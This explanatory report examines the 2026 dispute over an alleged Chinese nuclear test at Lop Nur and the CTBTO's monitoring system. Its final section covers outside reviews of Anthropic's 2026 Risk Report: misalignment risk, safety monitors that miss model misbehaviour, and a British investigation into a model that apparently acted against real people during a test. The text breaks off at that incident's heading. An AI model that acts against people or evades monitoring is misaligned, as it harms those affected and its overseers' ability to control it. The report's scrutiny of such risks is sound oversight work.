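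Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion at the Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything else. He also said the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

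Floyd then said in a second statement that CTBTO stations had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 universal time on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

The change puzzled Shigeru Osugi, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) suggests that the United States and the CTBTO may have been in contact before the second statement. Or the CTBTO may not have known what time to look at until then, since DiNanno's speech gave only the date.

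The two statements don't contradict each other, because a network can detect a tremor without finding that it resembles a nuclear test. But the first was easy to mistake for a finding that China had not conducted a test. The treaty's negotiators had decided that the IDC should not make such judgments, yet a short press statement from Vienna gave China something close to a judgment in its favor.

China has not offered its own explanation of the tremors. On 25 February a journalist asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about the CTBTO's second statement. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026), she called the accusation "entirely groundless" and said Washington was looking for an excuse to resume testing. She did not mention the seismic events.

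### What a single station can show

NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18. The compressional (P) waves were strong compared with the shear (S) waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR warned in its statement of 19 February that natural earthquakes "can produce similar patterns", especially when analysts have data from only one high-quality station. Liang reports that NORSAR concluded it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place".

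Relying on one station is a problem because earthquakes don't send out waves evenly. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so it produces strong P waves in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the strength of the P and S waves depends on the direction they travel. A station in the wrong place can therefore record an earthquake that looks like an explosion. Several stations on different sides would usually reveal the difference.

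The judgement was much easier for a later event near Lop Nur, which produced a stronger signal. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied this magnitude 4.8 tremor, whose ground motion was roughly a hundred times that of the 2020 event. They could compare recordings from across central Asia, which looked more like those of the region's earlier earthquakes than those of China's nuclear tests. They also found weaker signals at stations in China, Europe and Australia, probably because the earthquake sent less energy in those directions.

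The location of the 2020 event is also uncertain. *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing for diplomats by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), reports that Yeaw named the station as Makanchi. Makanchi is an array, so it can give a rough location by itself. At a distance of 720 kilometres, however, an error of five degrees in the measured direction of the waves would move the location by about 63 kilometres.

The CTBTO's approximate coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. Osugi notes that both are more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. In 1997 the location was enough to rule out Russia's test site, but the margins of error for these weak signals may be large enough to include Lop Nur.

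On 23 February, Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the recording indicated a single explosion, which would argue against another innocent explanation, a blast at a mine. Mines usually set off many charges in quick succession, which spreads out the signal. He called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). That was weaker than his statement six days earlier that there was "very little possibility" of anything else, although he did not withdraw the accusation.

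SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from an institute that advises the German government, makes firmer claims than the seismologists do. It describes two distinct explosions beneath the test site, then suggests that the second signal came from a cavity collapsing after a decoupled test. A collapse would have to happen in the same place as the explosion. The CTBTO's locations put the two events too far apart for that, and if those locations are inaccurate, they can't show that either event was beneath the test site. The collapse theory also needs support from other stations. SWP says that national stations also recorded the event, but it does not give their measurements.

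Even if the event were confirmed as an explosion, it might have been a chemical one, which the treaty allows. Osugi points out that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from June 2020, though a small, well-sealed nuclear test might not have left any to detect.

### From magnitude to yield

The usual formula for a tightly packed explosion in hard rock gives the yield that would produce a magnitude of 2.75:

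log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ −2.27

That is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes of TNT. NORSAR estimated between 3 and 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. SWP reports a US State Department estimate of 10 tons. The formula gives the same result with a constant of 4.25, the value used earlier for North Korea's 2010 tremor. Different assumptions about the rock could therefore explain the differences between the estimates.

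The yield estimates are all rough, because an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the yield by a factor of 2.5, and seismologists derived the formula for converting magnitude to yield from much larger explosions. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, initially suggested a yield of "perhaps tens of tons" to NPR, the US public broadcaster (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

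If the event was a decoupled explosion, its true yield could be much larger than its apparent yield. An explosion packed into rock crushes and cracks it, producing strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure falls before it reaches the walls, so the rock mostly flexes and the waves are weaker. Liang, citing the National Research Council's 2012 review, says decoupling reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock and by up to 70 in salt, the highest reduction on record. Kitov gives a factor of only about 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on chemical explosions.

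Multiplying the apparent yield by these factors gives the possible true yield:

| Where the device exploded | Reduction factor | True yield if it looked like 5.4 tonnes | True yield over NORSAR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly into rock | 1 | 5.4 tonnes | 3–15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 27–54 tonnes | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 108–216 tonnes | 60–600 tonnes |
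| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 378 tonnes | 210–1,050 tonnes |

Analysts disagree about whether the salt figure could apply. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But according to Liang, China carried out its earlier tests there in granite and other rock. The salt in a lake bed also may not be thick enough to hold a deep cavity. The hard-rock factors therefore seem safer to use.

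A large cavity would also take a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would require a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, a 200-tonne explosion would need about 6,700 cubic metres, a sphere about 12 metres in radius. Kitov warns that vaporised material could still escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. According to the 2012 review, uncertainty over the amount of decoupling would be a serious technical challenge.

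What China could have gained from a test would depend on its size. According to Liang, the 2012 review found that tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and with simple low-yield devices. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could work on better implosion designs, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material. The same recording could therefore come from a fairly limited experiment or from a test that helped improve China's weapons.

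The signal could also have come from something legal. SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would strongly suggest a nuclear explosion, because chemical blasts in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But SWP gets those figures by assuming a decoupled explosion, which is part of what the United States needs to prove. Without decoupling, a few tons of chemical explosive would be enough to produce the signal.

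### Searching images and recordings again

Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked for publicly available evidence. They compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant changes. They acknowledge that a test might have left no visible trace or taken place elsewhere on the site.

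They also searched earthquake databases and found nothing at the test site that day. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 p.m. local time and a depth of 10 kilometres. This is almost certainly the event that the IDC's reviewed bulletin lists at 10:38 universal time, 80 minutes after the alleged test. The bulletin lists no other event in the surrounding region on 22 June.

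The 09:18 signals are missing from the bulletin because detection by one good station is not enough for an event to be listed. A government that read only the bulletin would have found no sign of the event Washington was talking about. It would have needed the raw recordings and someone able to search them.

Kitov had seen the event's date in the news but did not know the time, so he used cross-correlation to search three full days of IMS data, from 21 to 23 June. He used 76 known events as templates, covering an area from 38 to 45 degrees north and 84 to 93 degrees east. The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June.

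Twenty of the 30 events fell between 06:00 and 15:00 universal time, or roughly noon to 9 p.m. local solar time at Lop Nur. Only one came between midnight and 06:00. Earthquakes happen at all hours, so Kitov thought that most of these events were probably open-pit mining or other industrial activity. Most were also in places already known for earthquakes or blasting.

So many small events are missing from the bulletin that a tremor on the day of the alleged test is less suspicious than it might seem. But Kitov did not identify any of the 30 as the alleged test, and he did not rule out a test. No analyst had reviewed the matches. His templates came from IDC bulletins that began in 2003, and China's last declared test was in 1996, so the templates probably did not include a known nuclear explosion.

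Recordings of China's old tests might work better. Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory say that templates from known test sites may reveal explosions of a few tons or less. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, Dengler (2026) maps ten documented Chinese tests from 1990 to 1996 that could be used for comparison. Yeaw said the US conclusion rested on comparisons with past events. Outside analysts could check that conclusion more thoroughly if the United States published the list of events, the stations it used and the wave ratios it measured.

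They would also want to see how many earthquakes the same method wrongly classed as explosions, because a good match with past explosions means little without that error rate. This kind of misclassification was a problem in the dispute over North Korea's 2010 tremor.

### What Washington may know

The United States could have much stronger evidence than the seismic signal. Intercepted messages, a human source or satellite images of equipment might show that China had prepared and carried out a nuclear test. Publishing such evidence could expose the source or help China hide a future test. Brumfiel reports that Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether he had more than the public seismic readings. In a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KRDO, a former senior US official said that information about the 2020 test had been declassified.

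Other signs suggest that the accusation rests on more than one tremor. According to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, The Washington Post reported on 9 March that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small nuclear tests in recent years. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that US experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 might have helped analysts reinterpret older data. That could explain why DiNanno was much more definite than earlier US reports.

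Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the charge seriously. He told Brumfiel that secret intelligence might support it, and that it fitted years of activity at Lop Nur, where China has dug at least one new tunnel and built more housing. China also has a stronger motive to test than the United States, because it has carried out only 45 declared tests, compared with more than a thousand, and its scientists would learn more from each new test.

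But activity at a test site is weak evidence by itself, as the CIA's mistake over the Kara Sea showed. The United States also runs underground experiments in Nevada that use small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction.

The US government also had a political interest in the accusation. President Trump had called in October 2025 for nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno presented the charge as explaining what Trump meant. This gives other governments a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the charge false. Yeaw acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust US assessments, and said he believed "more will be coming", according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira. In August SWP still considered the available evidence inconclusive and wanted more information from the United States.

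The shared recordings are enough to reject Yeaw's claim that the signal was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". NORSAR's experts could not rule out an earthquake from the seismic evidence. But this does not clear China, because the United States may have good evidence that it hasn't published. A government without access to US intelligence could reasonably treat the charge as possible but unproven.

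### The recordings China has not released

Recordings from Chinese instruments near Lop Nur could probably do more to settle the question than those from the station in Kazakhstan. China clearly has instruments outside the treaty network, since researchers used some of them to study North Korea's 2010 tremor. Similar recordings from near Lop Nur might establish the event's location and show whether the waves varied with direction, as they would in an earthquake. The equal-access rule does not cover such recordings, and other states can't make China share them.

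According to the Associated Press, Yeaw also complained that China had refused in talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its test site in Nevada. China's treaty stations had resumed sending data in 2019, but nobody has publicly used their data to resolve the dispute.

China could voluntarily release its national recordings, which would probably support its denial if the event was an earthquake. Withholding them does not prove that China conducted a nuclear test, because it may have other reasons, such as protecting a legal military experiment. But China is then asking others to take its word, much as the United States does when it withholds its intelligence.

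### Diplomacy without a verdict

Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone". He said that the technology to improve it existed, at a cost, and that governments could take voluntary steps before the treaty enters into force. Even if inspections were possible now, they would be too late to find short-lived radioactive gases from 2020.

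Osugi suggests that confidence-building might have prevented the dispute, since China could have given advance notice of explosions above 300 tonnes. Such notice would have helped only if China had been planning a chemical blast that large, and an ordinary explosion of 5 tonnes would fall far below the threshold.

Most governments had little to gain from taking sides. Before the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected non-aligned countries to refuse to criticise China on the basis of US claims, and thought the conference would be unable to name particular states. In August SWP advised Germany to take possible Chinese violations seriously, while admitting that Germany could do little about them.

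The United States continued to press China in private. Political Wire quoted a Wall Street Journal report on the talks in *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Another summary, Govorit Moskva's *WSJ*, said that China had denied testing, that the two sides were discussing new ways to verify compliance, and that another round of talks was planned for October.

On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test. Experiments like this could give analysts a recent event with a known cause, size and cavity, which they lacked in the 2020 case. Other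 countries would benefit fully only if the United States published the details.

In October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for them. China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which says the talks covered US national laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities. Reciprocal visits would be a real change, because China had turned down an earlier invitation to Nevada from the Biden administration. But these visits would give other countries no right to see what the visitors found.

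## Which states can use the data

In August 2025, 153 of the treaty's 187 signatories had access to the monitoring data, through about 2,000 authorised users, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The other 34 were not using their right to access. Some of the states with access made little use of the data.

A government needs both an account and people who can search the raw recordings. The IDC's bulletin is not enough on its own, because the signal behind the US accusation over June 2020 was missing from it.

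### How much states use their access

Each state with access has about 13 authorised users on average. The IDC distributes about 14 terabytes of data and products a year. According to the CTBTO, SeedLink, a service that streams recordings to users' computers, delivered an average of 600 gigabytes a month in 2024 and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025. Demand for raw recordings is growing, but a few large centres could account for most of the increase, so these figures don't show how many states do their own analysis.

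A software trial gives a better idea of how many centres analyse events in detail. The United States donated a new program for reviewing events by hand, and 25 NDCs sent the CTBTO feedback on it before the trial ended in July 2025. There may be more than 25 capable centres, since some probably didn't take part. Still, 25 is a small fraction of the 153 states with access.

Lack of money explains only some of the gap. In 2025 the CTBTO helped Somalia and Latvia set up national data centres. Somalia is very poor and had signed the treaty only two years earlier. But Latvia is in the European Union and ratified the treaty in 2001, so it could presumably have afforded a centre long before. A government that doesn't expect to need its own opinion on a nuclear test has little reason to pay for a centre.

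### What a national data centre needs

CTBTO's *The Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification* (2025) says a centre needs both competent staff and an organisation that can support them. Staffing is probably harder. A seismologist can review recordings of ground movement, but analysing radioactive samples and tracing the wind takes different training. The work can also last for months, as it did after North Korea's 2013 test. A country with only one trained analyst loses the ability to do this work if that person changes jobs.

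The equipment can be fairly modest. The CTBTO describes a centre in Yemen that runs on 42 solar panels and 12 batteries, connects to the internet through the satellite service Starlink and uses the free "NDC in a box" software. A country with an unreliable power grid can therefore still use the data. But someone has to pay for the connection and replace the batteries after the installers leave.

A centre also needs contact with the people who make foreign policy. *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification* (Chaari, 2025) describes an NDC's role as giving technical advice. If nobody at the foreign ministry knows whom to call, an earthquake institute that serves as the NDC could find a serious flaw in an accusation without affecting its government's position.

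### Equipment, training and practice

The CTBTO launched its National Data Centres for All initiative in June 2022. *Data Centres for All Initiative (NDCs4All)* (Sanchez Lorenzo, 2023) gives the initiative's purpose as "equal distribution of Treaty benefits". The initiative donates equipment to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, according to the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*.

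By the end of 2025, CTBTO reported these results:

| Result since 2022 | States |
|---|---|
| Created or reactivated a secure account | 13 |
| Established or re-established an NDC | 17 |
| Received equipment | 19 |

Some of these states evidently had an account or a centre before and let it lapse, so the new accounts and centres could lapse too. The figures also count only what states have received and set up. The CTBTO is now trying to measure what states do with it by tracking how much data the new centres use and interviewing their staff.

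In 2025 the initiative installed equipment in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, Solomon Islands and Yemen, and the CTBTO also installed systems in Jamaica, Lebanon, Mexico, South Africa and Tunisia. Mexico and South Africa have much larger economies than the other countries, which again suggests that poverty is not the only obstacle.

Training reaches more countries, and the CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 NDC staff and station operators since 1999. About 560 people took part in its 24 events in 2025, an average of three per signatory. Eight of those events were for station operators, and maintaining an instrument takes different skills from interpreting its recordings. There are also courses for analysts, such as one in Vienna in 2024 that taught participants from 12 countries, including Ethiopia, Guatemala and Yemen, to retrieve and analyse seismic and sound recordings.

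The free software also narrows the gap. Its radionuclide package includes the same version of the analysis program that the IDC uses, so a national analyst can examine a sample with the same tools as the staff in Vienna. Recent releases make it easier to add data from local stations, which may have recorded a small event more clearly than the IMS did.

States can also influence how the IDC works if they have experts to send to Working Group B, the member states' technical body. In 2025 the CTBTO helped 16 experts take part, from countries including Bolivia, Ghana and Madagascar. That year the group approved a machine-learning system called NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts who prepare the reviewed bulletin. NET-VISA uses probabilities to work out which events best explain the signals across the whole network. Such decisions matter a lot to states that rely on the bulletin,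 because they affect which events the analysts see first.

The CTBTO and the national centres also hold preparedness exercises, in which national teams analyse an invented event. The CTBTO uses them to assess the centres' performance and learn what help they need. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can see which teams misread the event and why, which nobody could do when analysts disagreed about North Korea in 2010. Good results would still be limited evidence of how a centre would perform in a crisis, when an ally might be pressing the centre's government to agree.

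### Can a few good centres check a claim for everyone?

A state that can't analyse recordings will usually rely on the IDC's bulletin or on an ally. The bulletin has gaps, and an ally with excellent analysts may also be the country accusing another of a nuclear test.

In 2015 the CTBTO's entire budget was about $126 million, while the branch of the US government that included its office for detecting nuclear explosions had $393 million, according to EARTH Magazine. Not all of that money went on monitoring tests. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the magazine that the United States and other developed nations would always look first to their own capabilities and intelligence. Many other members have no monitoring system besides the shared one.

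Not every state needs a first-rate centre, however. A mistaken accusation can collapse after one competent group finds the error and publishes its reasoning. Suppose that each capable centre has a 30% chance of finding the mistake and saying so publicly, and that the centres work independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.7ⁿ

n is the number of centres. With five centres, the chance is about 83%, and with ten, about 97%. Another hundred centres that only read the bulletin would add almost nothing. The 30% figure is only an illustration, and real centres are not fully independent. If they all use the same software and model of the Earth's structure, they may all make the same mistake.

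Past cases partly support this idea. NORSAR's analysis helped undermine the US claim about the Kara Sea, and its caution about the 2020 event gave every government a reason to doubt US certainty. NORSAR is based in Norway, a US ally, so its findings were hard to dismiss as hostile propaganda.

Norway's alliance with the United States would make a Norwegian finding that supported the United States less convincing, at least in Beijing or Moscow. A few capable centres are enough only if some of them are in countries outside the rival alliances. Otherwise, many governments may choose whom to believe by political loyalty. Extra centres will also produce some false alarms, so they need to publish their measurements as well as their conclusions.

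A small state would still need someone who can read competing analyses and ask how many stations each side used, how large the margin of error is and how often the method mistakes earthquakes for explosions. Employing such a person is much cheaper than running a full centre, and is probably the more realistic goal for many countries.

### Sharing the work with neighbours

Neighbouring countries could also pool their analysts. A joint centre could employ specialists whom no single member could afford, such as one for radioactive samples and another for seismic signals. The members could combine recordings from their national stations, and their knowledge of local mines and earthquake zones might help them recognise a harmless event that puzzled analysts farther away.

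Some of the contacts that a shared centre would need already exist. In 2025 the CTBTO held workshops in Tunisia for French-speaking NDCs and in Peru for Spanish-speaking NDCs, as well as an East Asian regional workshop in Vietnam. Jamaica's NDC is the earthquake unit of the University of the West Indies, which serves countries across the Caribbean. A regional university like this could host a shared centre. But workshops alone don't produce joint analysis, and someone would have to pay for permanent staff.

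Regional centres would be hardest to run where suspicion is greatest. If the accused state were a member, it might try to delay or soften the analysis. The largest member could also choose the staff and dominate the work. One solution would be to publish only measurements and margins of error and let each government reach its own verdict, much as the IDC does. Members could then share the expensive work without agreeing on whom to blame.

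### Who pays for the system

The UN scale of assessments, which depends mainly on the size of each country's economy, determines how much each member owes the CTBTO. The US share was 22% of the budget in 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. The same share of the 2025 budget would be about $31 million.

CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025, 2026) gives the number of states that had paid and the position of three large powers.

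| | 2025 dues, at 31 December 2025 | 2026 dues, at 23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States that had paid in full | 104 | 95 |
| States that had paid in part | 20 | 27 |
| China | Paid in full | Paid in part |
| Russia | Paid in full | Paid in part |
| United States | Paid in part | No payment listed |

The 2026 figures cover less than eight months, so they can't be fairly compared with those for a full year. But 2025 had a serious shortfall of roughly $22 million, probably mostly because the United States paid only part of its dues. The CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues by the end of December, compared with about 95% a year earlier. The 2026 budget is the same in cash terms as the 2025 budget, so inflation will reduce what it can buy.

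*EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring effort. The body that monitors the chemical weapons ban is already in worse trouble. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. It might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

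The United States has fallen behind on its payments to the CTBTO before. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the country lost its voting rights in May 2007, when it owed $38 million. Officials in Vienna worried that other countries would follow its example. Under the treaty, a state in arrears still receives the data, which protects poor countries but also lets a rich one withhold money without losing it.

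Some American critics think their country already pays too much. The Hudson Institute complains of "double billing", because the Department of Defense pays for the US monitoring stations while US dues help run stations elsewhere. It wants the CTBTO to pay most of the American stations' costs. That might be fairer to US taxpayers, but the CTBTO's budget is frozen, so it would have to take the money from its other spending.

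Funding to help poorer states use the data could be easy to cut. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 would have restricted all US funding for the CTBTO except for the monitoring system. Such a cut would keep the stations running but leave less money to teach other governments to use the recordings. The data centres initiative already depends partly on voluntary contributions from the European Union and Monaco. Member states also let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of an earlier budget surplus, of which $2.3 million went to training and other capacity building.

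### Earthquakes and tsunamis

Most governments will never accuse anyone of a nuclear test, so they need another reason to maintain a national data centre. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said in 2015 that monitoring nuclear tests was not a priority for developing countries and that the organisation had to look for other benefits from its technology.

The most obvious benefit is tsunami warning. Randy Bell, then director of the IDC, told EARTH Magazine that some people had once wanted to reserve the data for test monitoring. That changed after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people and which the network's sensors detected. The CTBTO began working with tsunami warning centres, and by the end of 2025 it had signed warning agreements with 22 states, most recently Cuba and Peru.

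Robert Floyd, the current head of the CTBTO, says member states use the data every day to manage natural disasters (*Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States, Says CTBTO Chief*, The Astana Times). Infrasound stations can also detect distant volcanic eruptions, which may help aircraft avoid ash.

Using the data to locate earthquakes and warn of tsunamis also helps states monitor nuclear tests. Suspected tests may be years apart, and a centre that worked only on them would struggle to justify its budget or keep its staff in practice. An analyst who locates earthquakes every day will be much better prepared to locate a suspicious tremor. But analysts learn nothing about radioactive xenon from tsunami warning, so a good earthquake institute may need outside help with the evidence that could show an explosion was nuclear.

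### What scientists and the public can see

Researchers outside the national centres need a contract to get IMS data. The conditions in CTBTO's *vDec*, a guide for applicants, are fairly strict:

- As a rule, an organisation must apply, not an individual researcher.
- The CTBTO must approve the project and provides only the data it needs, for a limited period and area.
- No more than three people may request data under a contract.
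- Researchers may publish their results but not the raw recordings, and they may not pass the data on.

These conditions make it harder to check a published result. To get the recordings, a seismologist who doubts another's finding needs their institution to apply for its own contract, which takes time and may fail. Because access depends on the CTBTO's approval, researchers also can't count on having the data to test a sensitive political claim. In 1997 and 2012 the Columbia seismologists could work quickly because they used open stations outside the treaty network.

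Host states agreed to provide data for treaty monitoring, and some might be less willing to keep sending them if anyone could use them to examine their mines or military sites. But many seismologists already share recordings freely, and the CTBTO gains from outside work. Bell pointed out that a researcher who finds a better way to pick whale calls or meteors out of the noise may also help the IDC detect smaller explosions.

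During the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the network's infrasound stations detected the explosion at the power plant, and its radionuclide stations tracked the radioactive material around the world. Governments with access to the network could compare those readings with what Japan and the plant's operator were saying, but members of the public under the plume had no right to see them.

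The case for releasing such readings is strong, because people want to know whether they are in danger and may not trust the government responsible for the plant. The main argument against releasing them is that raw readings are easy to misunderstand. The stations can detect traces of radioactivity far too small to harm anyone, so a map of detections could alarm people in countries that face no real risk.

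The CTBTO could deal with most of that problem by publishing the readings alongside the levels that would threaten health, and by explaining the uncertainty clearly. Member states would need to agree on this before the next accident, because afterwards the country responsible would have an obvious reason to object.

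## Two outside checks on AI risk findings in 2026

In the nuclear disputes, outsiders exposed doubtful claims because they could examine the evidence for themselves. In 2026 two organisations tried to do the same with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. METR, a US nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, working from the company's account of the evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, had the original records when it investigated why one of those models had acted against real people during a test.

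### Anthropic's finding

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page document covers February to July and rates several kinds of catastrophic risk. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses methods its developer did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

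Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. Six concern the models and their safeguards, and an outsider would need different evidence to check each one.

| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Test transcripts and the models themselves |
| Known misalignment should cause little harm | Records of past incidents |
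| Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, which nobody has found, is very unlikely | Training records and alignment tests |
| Undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations should cause little harm | Tests in many different settings |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment | Monitoring logs, including cases the monitors missed |
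| Safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent one from undiscovered misalignment throughout a model | The same logs, and tests with models trained to misbehave |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

These claims partly support one another. If Anthropic's tests missed a serious flaw, the monitors might still catch the model misbehaving. But Anthropic was less confident in the safeguards in the worst case, where a flaw affects everything the model does. It also listed reasons the whole argument might fail, such as that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thought, or might gain dangerous abilities suddenly as they grew larger.

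The public text included some embarrassing facts. A commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unrestricted and unmonitored. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Only Anthropic could have found that gap, and its earlier risk rating had not allowed for it.

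### What METR read and how it reasoned

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on the internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They did not search transcripts for incidents Anthropic had missed or run their own tests. Their access was like that of a national data centre that receives a fuller bulletin than the public does but no recordings.

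The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found that examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public text would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

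A simple model shows why METR could accept the overall rating while doubting the safeguards:

risk = chance the model is badly misaligned × chance it could then cause a catastrophe × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose a public reader puts these chances at 10%, 1% and 10%, which makes the risk 0.01%. If the withheld examples raise the chance of safeguards failing to 40%, the risk becomes 0.04%, which is four times as high but may still count as low. Now suppose a later model is much more capable, and the middle figure rises to 50%. The public reader would estimate the risk at 0.5%, while a reader who had seen the examples would estimate it at 2%. These figures are invented, but they show how missing evidence that barely affects today's rating can greatly change the next one.

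Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But another government would need those same details to judge whether the monitor works.

METR's conclusion still depended on judgement, since it had no standard test that the models could pass or fail. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims. She points out that companies seldom make structured claims that anyone can clearly prove wrong, and that training may teach models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer. Readers of a Risk Report also have no agreed formula for turning it into a level of risk, whereas a seismologist can recalculate a magnitude from the recordings.

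### Anthropic's control over the review

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text. METR made minor changes, mostly to the wording, in response to feedback.

The veto therefore seems to have done no harm in this case, but the review was also fairly favourable on the main question, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if METR had concluded that the risk was high. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, outsiders might never have learned that it existed.

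METR's access has varied between reviews. For its March 2026 review of an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced much wider access for six METR staff, including company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

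METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined another part of the same Risk Report, on AI models that speed up AI research. METR had more information for this review, because Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private text. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models available on 15 July might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger.

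Because of that right of disclosure, other governments know when a conclusion depends on redacted evidence. They still can't see the evidence, but they can treat the conclusion more cautiously.

The reviews were also slow by the standards of nuclear monitoring. METR's October review came out more than two months after the Risk Report, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. A government deciding whether to allow Mythos 5.1 into its hospitals or ministries would have had an outside review of the earlier model.

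### The incident in the British test

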